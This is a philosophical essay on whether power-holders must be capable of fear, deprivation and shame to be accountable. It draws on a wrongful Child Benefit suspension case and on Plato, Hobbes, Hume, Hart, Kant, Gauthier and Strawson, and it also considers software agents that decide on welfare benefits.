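# Must those who hold power be able to feel fear, deprivation and shame in order to be held accountable?

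## What does it mean to say that power depends on vulnerability?

People who hold power over others usually have something to lose. An official who takes bribes can go to prison, and a minister who lies to parliament can lose both office and reputation. Law and politics restrain power largely by threatening its holders with losses they mind. One view in moral and political philosophy holds that power can be accountable to others, and legitimate, only if its holder is vulnerable, meaning open to harm that it minds. The rival view treats fear, deprivation and shame as one means of control among several, well suited to human beings but replaceable for other kinds of power-holder. The dispute has long concerned companies and states, which have great power but no nervous system, and more recently it has extended to software that makes decisions about people.

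A wrongly stopped welfare payment shows the difference. In 2025 HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, stopped Child Benefit for about 23,500 claimants because travel data suggested that they had left the country for good, according to the BBC's *HMRC to review suspending 23,500 child benefit payments*. Eve Craven lost hers after five days in New York with her son, though the benefit normally stops only after eight weeks abroad. The news site The Detail reported in *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* that more than 17,000 families had been wrongly cut off. Some of the faulty travel records were bookings for flights that nobody had taken.

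Suppose first that an official makes such a mistake. She can lose her job, her pension and her colleagues' respect, and if she acted corruptly she can go to prison. She would mind all of that, and she might also lie awake over the family.

If a company runs the checks under contract, it can lose money, the contract and its reputation with other customers, and in the extreme case a court can wind it up. Its managers and shareholders would mind, some of them a great deal, but it is doubtful that the company itself would mind anything beyond what they do. After a fine, it may change its procedures, or it may change only its prices.

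Software already has a part in such decisions. Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have paid for AI that analyses cases in SNAP, the American food-assistance programme, and flags possible problems (Blake, *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*). Even older systems can do serious harm. *'I just wanted to give up'* (Pradhan, Liss and Wells, 2026) describes how Marie Noon, a former bank manager, lost public health insurance she was eligible for because of an error in Michigan's benefits system. It took her months to get the decision reversed. A software agent that stopped payments by itself would go further than flagging problems. Its operator could restrict it, retrain it or switch it off, so in a sense it too has things to lose. For the sake of argument, we can suppose that it would not mind any of them.

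The family is short of the same money in each case. What changes is what anyone can do to whoever stopped it.

### Power and accountability

Power here means the ability to affect another's interests at one's own discretion. *Why bioethics needs a concept of vulnerability* (Rogers, Mackenzie and Dodds, 2012) summarises the political theorist Robert Goodin's account of a particularly dangerous form of it, in which one party has discretionary control over resources that another needs and cannot get elsewhere. An official who decides on Child Benefit has this kind of power over a family with no savings. Goodin also regarded vulnerability as a relation, since a person is vulnerable to particular agents with respect to particular threats. Power over someone and that person's vulnerability are then the same relation described from opposite sides. Hardly anyone would deny that power depends on the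 vulnerability of those subject to it, because control over a payment gives little hold over people who do not need it. The disputed claim is that the official must be vulnerable too, either to the family or to somebody acting on its behalf.

A few terms help distinguish the three power-holders. A moral agent is one whom others can hold responsible, and a moral patient is one whom others can wrong. A healthy adult is both, but a newborn baby is only a patient. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether anything could be an agent without being a patient. A legal person is anything the law treats as able to hold rights and duties. The law grants this status for its own purposes, and both companies and the Whanganui River in New Zealand have it. The official is a moral agent, a moral patient and a legal person. The company is a legal person and also a group agent, meaning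 an organisation with aims and decisions of its own, but its moral standing is open to argument. The software agent is a legal person only if a legislature or court makes it one.

The most useful definition of accountability comes from Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), which describes it as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a single person, such as a minister or a journalist, or a body, such as a court or an audit office. The Child Benefit affair involved several forums. Members of Parliament on the Treasury Select Committee demanded answers, and HMRC apologised for any errors and began to review its decisions. The National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, then examined the scheme. Its report,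 *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), counted 23,794 enquiries in the first rollout, which HMRC had paused to deal with emerging problems, and compared the estimated savings of £60 million with an initial assumption of £128 million for the year. Auditors can seldom enforce anything themselves. Bovens notes that they expose waste or mismanagement and leave it to parliament to press the minister.

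Bovens argues that accountability requires the possibility of consequences, although some scholars think reporting and debate are enough. Without that possibility, he says, an actor merely provides information without committing itself to anything. He avoids the word "sanctions", partly because many ombudsmen secure redress without the power to punish. The consequences he has in mind include fines and disciplinary measures, but also the ordeal of answering questions in front of television cameras. Publicity destroyed the public image and career of Edith Cresson, a former European commissioner accused of nepotism. Bovens also counts vetoes, which let a forum block or amend an actor's decisions.

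Of these consequences, disgrace works only on someone who has a reputation, and works best on someone who cares about it, but a veto works on any actor. If a tribunal orders the payment restored, the family gets its money whatever the official, the company or the software feels about the order. So the definition requires consequences but does not require that they hurt. Bovens does write at one point that the actor must "feel obliged" to come forward, but the phrase seems to distinguish a duty from a favour and to imply nothing about emotion. He counts organisations among the actors, and his formal list of conditions says only that the actor is obliged.

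A defender of the thesis can fairly reply that a forum that can only reverse decisions one at a time, after the event, repairs damage without preventing it, which is poor control when there are tens of thousands of cases. Bovens himself points out that many actors anticipate a forum's bad verdict and adjust their policies beforehand. The defender can argue that an actor that minded nothing would have no reason to do this.

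### Bodily, material and social vulnerability

The legal theorist Martha Fineman brought vulnerability to its current prominence in law. In *The Vulnerable Subject*, Fineman (2008) based an account of equality on it, arguing that lawmakers should have in mind a "vulnerable subject" rather than the independent adult of liberal theory. The needs and abilities of this subject change over a lifetime, throughout which they rely on other people and on institutions. Fineman (2017) restated the idea in *Vulnerability and Inevitable Inequality*, describing vulnerability as a constant susceptibility to change in one's bodily and social well-being and concluding that no one is invulnerable.

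If that is right, every human power-holder meets the thesis's condition to some degree. Dictators fall ill like their subjects, but their money, guards and office give them more protection. The question about powerful people is therefore how exposed they are, whereas a company or a piece of software may not be exposed at all.

Fineman's concept is too broad to settle that second issue because it includes change for the better. Goodin's is also too broad. He defines vulnerability as susceptibility to harm to one's interests, and a company has an interest in keeping its contract. The words "that one minds" exclude the company unless somebody can show that something in it minds. The definition needs these words because, without them, a thesis about the capacity to feel would become a thesis about having assets.

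The harms that people mind fall roughly into three groups, and the opening of Mackenzie, Rogers and Dodds (2013), in *Vulnerability*, gives examples of each. Human beings are open to injury, illness and death, they have material needs, and as social creatures they are open to rejection, ostracism and humiliation. Deprivation is a material harm, but it can mean either going hungry, which requires a body, or losing assets, which requires only the ability to own them. A company can own assets, so a fine can cost it millions without depriving it in the way that a family that can't buy enough food is deprived.

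Shame is a social harm, and it too has a counterpart that requires no feeling, which is disgrace. Disgrace is a fact about what other people think, so anything with a standing among others can be disgraced, even if it has no body. Shame is the feeling of minding the disgrace. A company whose customers desert it after a scandal has certainly lost standing, but to say that it is ashamed is a further claim, and probably a figure of speech for the feelings of its staff.

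Fear does not belong to any single group, because people can fear pain, poverty or disgrace. To fear something is to anticipate a harm one would mind, and in humans fear is also a bodily event. Mackenzie and colleagues go further and hold that all vulnerability, whatever its source, is ultimately experienced in the body. On that account, even humiliation requires a living body, and neither the company nor the software agent could be vulnerable in the full sense, however much each stood to lose. But their claim is about humans, and extending it to other kinds of being would take a separate argument about whether feeling requires a body like ours.

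One of their distinctions separates dispositional vulnerability, which is potential, from occurrent vulnerability, which is actual. A family whose payment has stopped is in actual need. An official who could lose her job over it, but has not, is only potentially vulnerable, which is enough for her to be threatened. The thesis therefore requires only that the powerful be able to suffer.

The other distinction is between vulnerability that is inherent in being human and vulnerability that is situational, arising from a person's circumstances. Some situational vulnerability, called pathogenic, comes from abuse or injustice, or from remedies that backfire, as when a check meant to protect a benefit cuts off the people who depend on it. Laws cannot create inherent vulnerability, but constitutions deliberately create the situational kind. A rule that parliament may dismiss a minister, for example,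 makes the minister vulnerable to parliament.

### Four claims in one

"Power depends on vulnerability" can mean at least four things, and people who assert it often shift from one meaning to another. The benefit case gives an example of each.

- The deterrence claim: power can be restrained only if its holder can suffer a loss. The official checks the travel records twice because a careless decision could cost her the job.
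- The understanding claim: only a being that can suffer grasps what its power does to others, and so can be responsible for it. An official who has herself been short of money knows what a missed payment means in the week when the rent is due.
- The reciprocity claim: power over others is legitimate only if its holder is open to the same treatment. The official may stop the family's benefit because, if she had children, another official could stop hers under the same rules.
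- The recognition claim: a person who faces a grave decision has a right to a decision-maker who feels its weight. A mother who loses the money she lives on can demand that somebody take in what this does to her, even if the decision is correct.

The deterrence claim is about behaviour, and one clear case of a restrained power-holder that cannot suffer would refute it. Thomas Hobbes, David Hume and H. L. A. Hart made related claims when they connected justice or law with people's ability to hurt one another. The understanding claim is about minds, but it also moves from what a being understands to what others may blame it for, and this step relates to P. F. Strawson's work on resentment and guilt. The reciprocity and recognition claims are moral, so no statistic about error rates could refute them.

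An argument for one of the four is not an argument for the others, because the things they describe can occur separately in practice. Under a recent federal law, Blake reports, most American states whose SNAP payment error rate is 6 percent or more will eventually have to bear 5, 10 or 15 percent of the cost of benefits themselves. The national rate in the 2025 fiscal year was 10.62 percent. States have begun to look for ways to reduce errors, so the prospect of a loss is affecting what they do, although a state cannot itself go hungry. Nor does the pressure direct their efforts towards the people who do. A finance executive whom Blake quotes warned that stricter verification could also make benefits harder to get for those who qualify. The governors and budget directors may mind the loss on the state's behalf, but they are minding the bill rather than the hunger. Fines can likewise deter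 a company at risk of losing its contract, even though the company has no understanding of what a missed payment is like.

The opposite case is a remorseful tyrant. He fully understands what his orders do and is troubled by it, but no court or parliament has power over him. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens distinguishes accountability as a virtue, meaning a good quality in an official's conduct, from accountability as a mechanism, meaning an arrangement through which a forum can call an actor to account. The tyrant may have some of the virtue, but no mechanism applies to him, so his subjects can rely only on his conscience.

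Reciprocity is also easy to separate from the rest. Two officials who live under the same benefit rules might each decide the other's claim with indifference, while a judge with lifelong immunity might agonise over every sentence. Understanding and recognition are harder to separate, since nobody can feel the weight of a decision without some grasp of what it does. But understanding does not depend on recognition in the same way. If a being incapable of suffering could understand a family's hardship completely, the claim that understanding requires vulnerability would be false, but the family might still have a right to someone who was moved by their hardship.

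### Moral weight and legal weight

Susienka's *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), an article about AI, gives the fullest recent defence of the recognition claim. It argues that people who face life-altering decisions, such as a life sentence or the refusal of cover for a life-saving treatment, deserve to have them made and communicated by someone who appreciates what is at stake for that particular life. Such a person bears the moral weight of the decision by endorsing it as their own while aware of those stakes. The argument rests on what the philosopher Stephen Darwall called recognition respect, the respect due to people simply as human moral agents. On this view, people denied such respect are wronged even if an AI reaches the conclusion that human experts would have reached. Susienka holds that AI cannot bear moral weight because it lacks self-consciousness and emotion, has no body or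 one very unlike ours, and does not share the vulnerability from which compassion can grow.

Legal weight differs from moral weight. A decision has legal weight when it alters someone's rights or duties, and a power-holder bears that weight when the law can make it answer for the decision, for example by paying compensation. To bear legal weight, a power-holder needs legal personhood and something a court can act on, but it doesn't need to feel anything. The company that stops the benefit can therefore bear the full legal weight even if nobody in it bears the moral weight, while the remorseful tyrant bears only the moral weight. If the software agent stops the payment, the legal weight falls on whichever authority or firm put it to work. On Susienka's account, nobody bears the moral weight in that case unless a person adopts the decision as their own.

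Susienka doubts that the obvious remedy, having an official sign off what the software proposes, would do much, since people under pressure to be efficient seldom overrule the machine. Susienka also cites the legal scholar Karen Yeung's warning that such supervisors become "moral crumple zones", blamed for systems they only partly control. By Susienka's own standard, recognition also fails where responsibility is spread so thinly that nobody acknowledges carrying it, and that can happen in a human bureaucracy without AI. HMRC opened its 23,794 enquiries in about three months, and although its staff were all capable of fear, deprivation and shame, it is hard to believe that anyone felt the weight of each case.

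## Would beings who could not be hurt have any reason to be just?

The families whose Child Benefit HMRC stopped in 2025 could do almost nothing to the officials responsible, and had to rely on members of Parliament, auditors and reporters to act for them. Plato, Hobbes, Hume and Hart each imagined a version of a more extreme case, in which nobody can hurt those who hold power, and asked whether the powerful would still have a reason to treat others justly. Their texts contain the classic arguments for tying justice to vulnerability.

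The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Western Theories of Justice* starts from the dictionary's idea of justice as giving everyone their due. In these arguments, justice mostly means something narrower, the rules that protect people from violence, secure their possessions and hold them to their promises. Vulnerability might explain why societies have such rules, why people obey them, or why people ought to follow them even when they would rather not. These explanations are easy to confuse, and an argument that explains why societies have the rules can fail to show why people ought to follow them.

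### Gyges and the covenant-breaker

In Book II of Plato's *The Republic*, Glaucon defends a view he does not hold so that Socrates will refute it. On this view, people would most like to wrong others with impunity, and they most dread being wronged with no power to retaliate. Because they can't get away with wronging others or protect themselves from being wronged, they agree not to wrong one another. The view holds that justice is this compromise, and that a man strong enough to refuse it would be mad to accept.

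Glaucon then tells the story of Gyges, a shepherd who found a ring that made him invisible. Gyges seduced the queen of Lydia, killed the king with her help and took the throne. Glaucon claims that a just man and an unjust man would behave alike if each had such a ring. He also proposes the opposite test, which is to give a just man the worst possible reputation, so that people rack, blind and finally impale him, and see whether he stays just. Vulnerability works against justice in that test, because a frightened man would stop being just.

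On Glaucon's account, rules exist because people can harm one another, and people obey them because they expect to suffer if they don't. He gives no other reason why the rules bind, so anyone who can safely break them seems to have no reason to obey.

Gyges can still suffer when the ring makes him invisible. He can feel hunger and shame, and a guard who bumped into him could kill him. The ring removes only the risk of discovery. If Glaucon is right about him, the capacity for fear is not enough to restrain people in power, who must also expect to answer to someone. Secrecy and loyal guards can give human rulers much of the same protection as the ring.

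Glaucon's brother Adeimantus complains that parents praise justice only for the reputation it brings. Had they taught that injustice is the greatest evil a soul can contain, he says, everyone "would have been his own watchman". Socrates later defends something like this by comparing justice to health in the soul, which would give even a man whose ring made him invisible a reason to obey. But Adeimantus's watchman keeps watch because he fears the evil he might harbour, so the account still relies on fear. It would be as unlikely to move a man who did not mind having a corrupt soul as the threat of prison would be to move one who did not mind prison, though Plato would insist that the corruption harmed him all the same.

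In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes made fear central to his theory of the state. He argues in chapter 14 that words alone are too weak to hold people to their covenants, meaning agreements that someone still has to carry out. People may also be held to them by fear of the consequences of breaking their word, or by pride in appearing not to need to break it. Such pride is too rare to rely on, especially among people who pursue wealth or command, so "the passion to be reckoned upon is fear". In chapter 17 he concludes that covenants without the sword are only words, and that people therefore need a common power to keep them in awe.

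Hobbes goes further than Glaucon, because he thinks security also affects what people owe. He holds that the laws of nature always oblige people to want peace and good faith, but oblige them to act on those laws only where others will too, since anyone who kept promises among cheats would become their prey. On his view, vulnerability explains why the rules exist and why people obey them, and it also helps determine when people must act on them.

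In chapter 31 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes argues that people gave up their natural right to rule everyone else only because none of them could enforce it. A man of irresistible power would have had no reason not to rule as he saw fit, and Hobbes rests God's right to rule on this kind of power. No human sovereign has it. Although subjects cannot accuse their sovereign of breaking a covenant, because he made none with them, even the weakest of them can kill him by stealth or in a conspiracy.

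*Leviathan* also gives a reason to think that a being nobody could hurt might be less violent. Hobbes lists "diffidence", meaning distrust, among the causes of quarrel. People attack first because they are afraid of what others may do to them. An invulnerable being would lack this motive, though it would also have one less reason to keep its word. Whether it was more dangerous than a frightened tyrant would depend on what it wanted.

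### Weak creatures and giant crabs

Hume, in *Of Justice*, argues that justice arises solely from its usefulness to the public, and tests this by imagining changes to the human condition one at a time. If nature supplied everything in abundance, nobody would need property. In a famine or after a shipwreck, the rules of property give way to self-preservation. Justice would also have no use among perfectly generous people or perfect villains.

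Hume then imagines rational creatures who live among us but are so weak in body and mind that they could never "make us feel the effects of their resentment". In his view, the laws of humanity would require us to treat them gently, but we would owe them nothing as a matter of justice, and they could own nothing against our will. Our dealings with them would not amount to a society, because we would only command and they would only obey.

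The weaker creatures in Hume's example can suffer. Annette Baier remarks in *Hume on Resentment* that they resent being at our mercy but have no way to make us suffer for it. The stronger party consists of ordinary human beings, who can be injured and feel ashamed like anyone else and are invulnerable only to these creatures. On Hume's account, the fact that both sides can feel is not enough to produce justice.

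For Hume, mutual vulnerability helps explain why the rules of justice exist. It also explains why they bind, because he derives the obligation to follow them from their usefulness. If justice becomes totally useless, the obligation lapses. His example does little to explain why people obey rules that are already in force.

Most readers think the condition missing from Hume's example is rough equality of power. *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable* (Zagorac, 2015) cites an alternative from the philosopher Simon Hope, who thinks that equality of power draws attention to people's dependence on one another. Another of Hume's examples fits that reading. He supposes that nature had equipped each human being to survive and reproduce alone, and concludes that such a solitary being would be as incapable of justice as of conversation. This being need not be stronger than its neighbours,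 but it needs nothing from them. If dependence is what matters, a power-holder whom nobody could hurt, but who needed other people's labour or consent, would still fall within the scope of justice.

In *Separation of Law and Morals*, Hart (1958) changed a different feature by imagining people encased "like giant land crabs with an impenetrable carapace" and able to extract their food from the air. Rules against violence and the simplest rules of property would not be necessary for them as they are for us. Hart developed the idea in *Laws and Morals*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). Most people want to survive, and five facts about them give them a reason to have certain rules. They are vulnerable to bodily attack, roughly equal in strength, and limited in their altruism, their resources, and their understanding and strength of will. Any lasting legal system must therefore protect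 the persons, property and promises of at least some of its members. Hart called this the minimum content of natural law.

*Laws and Morals* explains why rules exist and treats obedience separately. People may obey out of calculation, concern for others or respect for the rules. Sanctions are necessary "not as the normal motive for obedience" but as a guarantee that those who obey willingly will not lose out to those who cheat. Fear plays a smaller role here than in Hobbes, because the threat has to deter only those who would otherwise break the rules.

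Hart does not make moral obligation depend on strength either. The balance of strength helps determine whom the law in fact protects, but it does not settle whom the law ought to protect. A legal system can give minimum protections to a ruling group and deny them to a large population of slaves, as many have done. Hart wrote that those left out would have no reason to obey except fear, and would have "every moral reason to revolt". Under Hume's principle, their treatment could be inhumane but not unjust.

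The two thought experiments concern opposite situations. Hume's creatures are easy to injure and cannot fight back, while Hart's giant crabs cannot injure one another at all. A rule against killing is pointless among the crabs because it would protect nobody. It would protect Hume's creatures very well, but the strong have no use for it. An invulnerable ruler of ordinary people would be as safe as Hart's crabs, with subjects as defenceless as Hume's creatures. The rule would have a clear purpose, but the ruler, whom it most needed to restrain, would gain nothing by accepting it.

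Hart comes closest to this case when he discusses equality, noting that even the strongest person has to sleep. If some people were vastly stronger than others and could do without rest, sanctions against them would fail, and the weak would have to submit on the best terms they could get. Hart thought states were a better example than giants and pygmies. For centuries, their unequal strength made organised sanctions impossible and confined international law to issues that states did not consider "vital".

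All of these imagined beings can feel. Gyges can merely avoid detection, and Hume's masters have victims who cannot harm them. Hart's crabs are safe from blows and hunger but might still be lonely or humiliated, in which case they would want rules about slander and broken promises. The thought experiments show what may happen when power-holders are no longer vulnerable to other people. They support a conclusion about beings that cannot suffer only if we also assume that others could not affect such beings in any way that mattered to them.

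### What the strong owe to the weak

Brian Barry, a British political philosopher, called the tradition that runs from Glaucon through Hobbes to part of Hume's thought "justice as mutual advantage". Zagorac reports one of his objections to it, in which human beings meet a species with far more advanced technology. We would then be in the position of Hume's weak creatures, and by his reasoning the species would owe us no justice. Most people would still think it unjust for the species to take everything we had, even if we could not stop it.

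Barry's other main objection is to treating justice as whatever bargain benefits everyone from where they now stand. *Someone Else's Shoes*, a review of Barry in the London Review of Books, explains that unequal advantage at the start of such a bargain produces unequal advantage at the end. The weak settle for less because they fear the strong will refuse to deal with them at all. Such a theory can explain why a truce holds, but it is odd to call the terms just when they only reflect who was stronger.

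The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* describes a permanent asymmetry of power between living people and those who will live later. We can damage the interests of people born in three hundred years, but they can never punish us for it. If we owed justice only to those who can retaliate, we could use up or poison whatever we liked without wronging future people. Anyone who thinks we would wrong them therefore rejects the idea that duties of justice require mutual vulnerability.

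In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), Martha Nussbaum argues that social contract theories confuse the question of who designs the principles of justice with the question of whom the principles are for. The imagined designers are roughly equal parties who expect to gain from cooperation. People with severe disabilities and animals are not among them, so the theories also leave them out of the group the principles are for. Nussbaum's own theory starts from the dignity of needy, mortal creatures and asks what each requires for a decent life. In her account, the vulnerability central to justice is that of those subject to power. Power-holders have a duty to them because they can be harmed, even if the power-holders themselves are safe from harm.

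A defender of Hume can answer that he excluded the weak creatures from justice but not from morality, since humanity still protects them. Zagorac concludes that this protection is insufficient. In her reading, people may feel humanity towards every sensitive being, but they tend to act on it only towards those close to them. Hume's own historical example supports her, because in it humanity failed along with justice. He writes that Europeans imagined themselves to be as far above the peoples he calls "barbarous Indians" as men are above animals, and threw off the restraints of justice "and even of humanity".

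*Hume on Resentment* suggests a more charitable reading, in which Hume means only that we cannot rely on conventions that serve the stronger party to protect the weaker one. On this reading, he is predicting how the powerful behave, and the prediction is hard to dispute. Barry and Nussbaum could both accept it without changing their view of what the strong owe.

Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) gives the most sweeping reply, that moral requirements apply to all rational beings. He argues that a command not to lie would not be a moral law if it applied only to humans. Anything that can act on reasons is therefore bound by morality, whether or not it can be hurt, and Gyges owes the king the same with or without the ring. Kant adds that a perfectly good will, which he calls holy, would not experience morality as a command, because it would do right by its own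 nature. On this view, threats have no part in making the moral law binding.

Hume had already described a view of this sort in *A Treatise of Human Nature*, attributing to the rationalists of his day the belief that right and wrong oblige even "the Deity himself". He objected that knowing what virtue requires is different from willing it, and that anyone who claims the law obliges every rational mind must show how the two are connected. Kantians think this demand is illegitimate if it implies that a duty lapses whenever someone does not care about it. They seem right, because we do not excuse a murderer for his indifference. But Hume's objection still has force against anyone who hopes to live safely under a power restrained only by its duty.

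### From being bound to complying

Kant's account leaves room for invulnerable beings who behave badly. A holy will complies with duty by definition, but freedom from fear does not make a will holy. An ambitious being with nothing to lose could recognise its duty and ignore it. Kant did not rely on good will in politics either. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795) he wrote that even a nation of devils could establish a state, provided they were intelligent, because institutions could set their selfish aims against one another. These devils are governable because they care what happens to them, whereas Hart held that no rules would be possible with devils "reckless of the cost to themselves".

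The contractarian David Gauthier tried to show that keeping an agreement can be rational even when nobody will punish a breach. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he compares two dispositions. "Straightforward maximisers" break an agreement whenever they would gain by it. "Constrained maximisers" keep agreements with people they expect to do the same. If nobody could tell the two types apart, straightforward maximisers would do better. But Gauthier thinks people are translucent, meaning that others can judge their dispositions imperfectly, though better than by guessing. Straightforward maximisers then lose partners, and over time a settled habit of keeping agreements can benefit people more.

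Whether it does depends on what each party could get without an agreement. Score a successful swindle as 1 and falling victim to one as 0. Let *c* be the value of an agreement that both sides keep and *u* the value of having no agreement, with *u* below *c*. Let *r* be the proportion of people who keep faith, *p* the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and *q* the chance that a cheat takes in an honest partner. Keeping faith is the better disposition when

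*p*/*q* > (1 − *u*)/(*c* − *u*) + (1 − *r*)*u*/(*r*(*c* − *u*)).

Suppose that half the population keeps faith, that an agreement is worth 2/3 to each party, and that having none is worth 1/3. Keeping faith then benefits honest people only if they are more than three times as likely to recognise each other as to fall for a cheat. If one party is strong enough to get 0.6 without an agreement, the ratio it requires rises from three to fifteen. The ratio grows without limit as the value of having no agreement (*u*) approaches the value of an agreement (*c*). Once the strong party can take as much as it could gain by agreement, it has no reason of this kind to keep faith with anyone.

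Gauthier accepts that a morality based on mutual benefit does not cover animals or people with the most severe congenital disabilities. He does forbid the parties to bring into the bargain any gains they made by leaving others worse off, which partly addresses Barry's complaint about unequal starting points. But the strong have a reason to respect this restriction only if they want the bargain.

The variables in Gauthier's calculation represent only how far an outcome satisfies a party's preferences, so his argument would apply to a being that nobody could injure or shame, as long as it wanted something that others could withhold. A defender of the thesis may reply that such a being minds losing their cooperation and is to that extent vulnerable. This reply saves the thesis by reducing "minding" to having preferences, but the thesis then no longer concerns fear, deprivation or shame. Gauthier's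 argument is better described as requiring dependence on others, which constitutions can create by making it impossible for an official to act alone.

Barry traced the motive for justice to a desire to justify one's actions to others on grounds they could not reasonably reject, an idea he borrowed from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. He thought this desire was an original human impulse that develops under the normal conditions of human life. The London Review of Books reviewer called it "an under-motivated motive" and doubted that so wide a concern could grow out of life as people actually live it. A being that never had a childhood or needed a neighbour would not have lived under those conditions, so there is more reason to doubt that it would develop the desire. Whether Glaucon was right that every human with a ring of invisibility would abuse it is an empirical question, and the record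 of officials who escape scrutiny bears on it more than any argument about rational wills.

Kant had a further reason to think that an unfeeling being might comply with the moral law. Human beings act morally out of respect for the law, which he describes as a feeling that reason produces in us and that humbles our self-conceit. According to the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), a being without any sensibility could not have this feeling and would not need it, since it would have no inclinations to pull against its reason. This assumes that only feelings can compete with duty. A being might pursue an aim relentlessly without feeling anything about it, and that aim could conflict with its duties to others just as greed does in us.

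Hume leaned the other way. In the first section of *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*, the book that contains *Of Justice*, he sets out the argument that morality would no longer tend to regulate our lives if we lost all warmth towards virtue and all disgust at vice. He thinks reason contributes a good deal to moral judgement, but the final verdict probably depends on a feeling that all humans share by nature. On this view, a being with no feelings at all might work out exactly what justice required and not act on it.

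But these are feelings about virtue and about other people, and someone could have them without being afraid for himself. They may still make him vulnerable in another way. On the interpretation Zagorac adopts, Hume's humanity depends on sympathy, the process by which other people's feelings are communicated to us, so a humane being would be open to at least the pain of others. Hume also writes of a "cool preference" for the good of mankind, and perhaps a being could have that without any pain. Such a being would be just for as long as the preference lasted, but if it faded, nobody would have any means of threatening the being.

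## Must an agent be able to feel blame in order to be held responsible?

People can blame a power-holder whom they cannot threaten. A family's anger at the official who stopped their benefit makes sense in a way that anger at a flood would not. When people blame someone, they treat them as a person who should have known better and could come to realize it. According to the understanding claim, only a being that can suffer is like this, because no other being grasps what its power does to people. If that is right, a power-holder without feelings could never be responsible.

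### When people stop resenting

In *Freedom and Resentment*, Strawson (1962) tried to settle a dispute about determinism, roughly the thesis that earlier causes fix everything people do. Those he called optimists thought blame and punishment would be justified even if determinism were true, because they regulate behaviour in useful ways. Pessimists objected that punishment is just only if people deserve it, and that nobody could deserve it if determinism were true. Strawson agreed with the pessimists that usefulness alone was the wrong kind of justification, but he thought what was missing could be found in ordinary human relationships rather than in metaphysics.

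Strawson starts from how much people care about others' attitudes towards them. If a man treads on your hand while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if he had done it out of contempt, but you will resent the contempt far more. Reactive attitudes such as resentment, gratitude and forgiveness respond to the good will, ill will or indifference that others show, and they rest on a demand for some degree of good will. On this account, people who resent others must be vulnerable themselves, since a being that did not mind contempt would have nothing to resent. Whether the people they blame must also be vulnerable is a further question.

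Strawson then considers the pleas that lead us to drop our resentment. Some, such as "He didn't know" and "He was pushed", change how we see the act. They show that the person bore us no ill will, and we still regard him as responsible in general. An official who could not have known that a travel record was false could offer this kind of excuse. Other pleas, which philosophers now call exemptions, change how we see the person, as when we learn that he is a small child or has severe delusions. We then move from a participant attitude, in which we deal with him as a party to a relationship, to an objective one, in which we see him as somebody to manage, treat or train. The objective attitude can include fear, pity and some kinds of love, but it excludes resentment and gratitude. It also allows us to fight or negotiate with him, but not to quarrel or reason with him.

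People can take the objective attitude towards normal adults too, as an aid to policy or a refuge from the strain of involvement, though Strawson thought they could not keep it up for long. He also thought that no theory about the causes of behaviour could make them give up resentment altogether. We exempt a deluded man because he is incapable of ordinary relationships, never because his behaviour had causes.

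Strawson's account includes guilt because he thought that the demands we make on others are connected to those we make on ourselves. We resent injuries to ourselves, we are indignant about injuries to others, and we feel guilt, remorse or shame about injuries we cause. The people he says we exempt include someone "wholly impervious to the self-reactive attitudes", who lacks a moral sense. Yet he also denies that offenders who accept punishment as their due must always feel "remorseful pangs"; they need only be ready to accept it. In human beings the readiness and the feeling usually go together, so Strawson did not have to say which of them mattered. Most of the later dispute is about that question.

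Strawson offers no outside justification for the reactive attitudes because he thinks they come with human society and do not need one. Biopolitical Philosophy's *Strawsonian Responsibility and the Capacities Criterion* (2025) reports objections from philosophers of disability and madness, who reject his exclusion of people he called insane or mentally disordered. One of them, Jules Holroyd, argues that basing responsibility on existing practices makes it hard to include the perspective of the people those practices exclude. Anyone who hopes to settle the status of companies or software by consulting our reactions faces the same difficulty. Those reactions can include too much, as when people get angry at printers, or too little, as when many people for centuries denied moral standing to other human beings.

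### From moral address to deserved guilt

Strawson's account explains excuses easily. When we blame someone, we are reacting to a lack of good will, so there is nothing to react to if good will was present (Holton, *Free Will XI*, lecture notes). Exemptions are harder to explain, because a small child can show plenty of ill will. Gary Watson's *Responsibility and the Limits of Evil* (1987) proposed that blame is a form of moral address. When we resent someone, we at least implicitly make a demand of him, and it makes no sense to address a demand to someone who cannot understand it.

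Watson tested the idea on Robert Harris, who shot two teenage boys in California in 1978 and then ate what was left of their hamburgers. Harris seemed so unresponsive to moral demands that there was little point in addressing any to him. *The limits of evil and the role of moral address* (1998), a defence of Strawson, explains that if this excused him, extreme evil would itself be an excuse. Watson's later work separated two kinds of responsibility, which a review on the legal site Jotwell illustrates with the psychopath. We can attribute cruelty to a psychopath as a fault of character, and blame him for it in that sense, without holding that he is answerable to our demands. Watson called this answerability "accountability", but he meant a moral status, not the relation between an actor and a forum that Bovens defined.

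Stephen Darwall, whose idea of recognition respect Susienka uses, asks what gives anyone the standing to make such demands. In *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006), he imagines someone standing on your foot. One reason for him to move is that your pain is bad, which gives a reason to anyone who could relieve it. Another is that you have the authority to tell him to get off. Darwall thinks moral obligation consists of reasons of the second kind, and that they presuppose a certain competence in the person addressed. He writes that if we hold people responsible, we must assume they can hold themselves responsible, by making the same demand of themselves from a standpoint we share.

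Andreas Brekke Carlsson's *Blameworthiness as Deserved Guilt* (2017) argues that to be blameworthy is to deserve to feel guilty. Other people's blame need not hurt anyone, since it may stay private or concern someone long dead, but guilt is painful by its nature. On his account, then, a blameworthy person deserves some suffering. Carlsson thinks this explains why we blame people only for what they could control, because it would be unfair for anyone to deserve pain over something that was not up to them.

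Of these accounts, only Carlsson's plainly requires felt emotion. Strawson's can be read either way. Watson and Darwall require that people understand a demand and can direct their conduct by it. Both could accept that an unfeeling being was responsible if it met this requirement, though they might doubt that any could. Their requirement is close to what philosophers call responsiveness to reasons. The Brains Blog's *Are Psychopaths Responsible?* divides this responsiveness into receptivity, the ability to recognise that something counts for or against an act, and reactivity, the ability to regulate one's behaviour accordingly.

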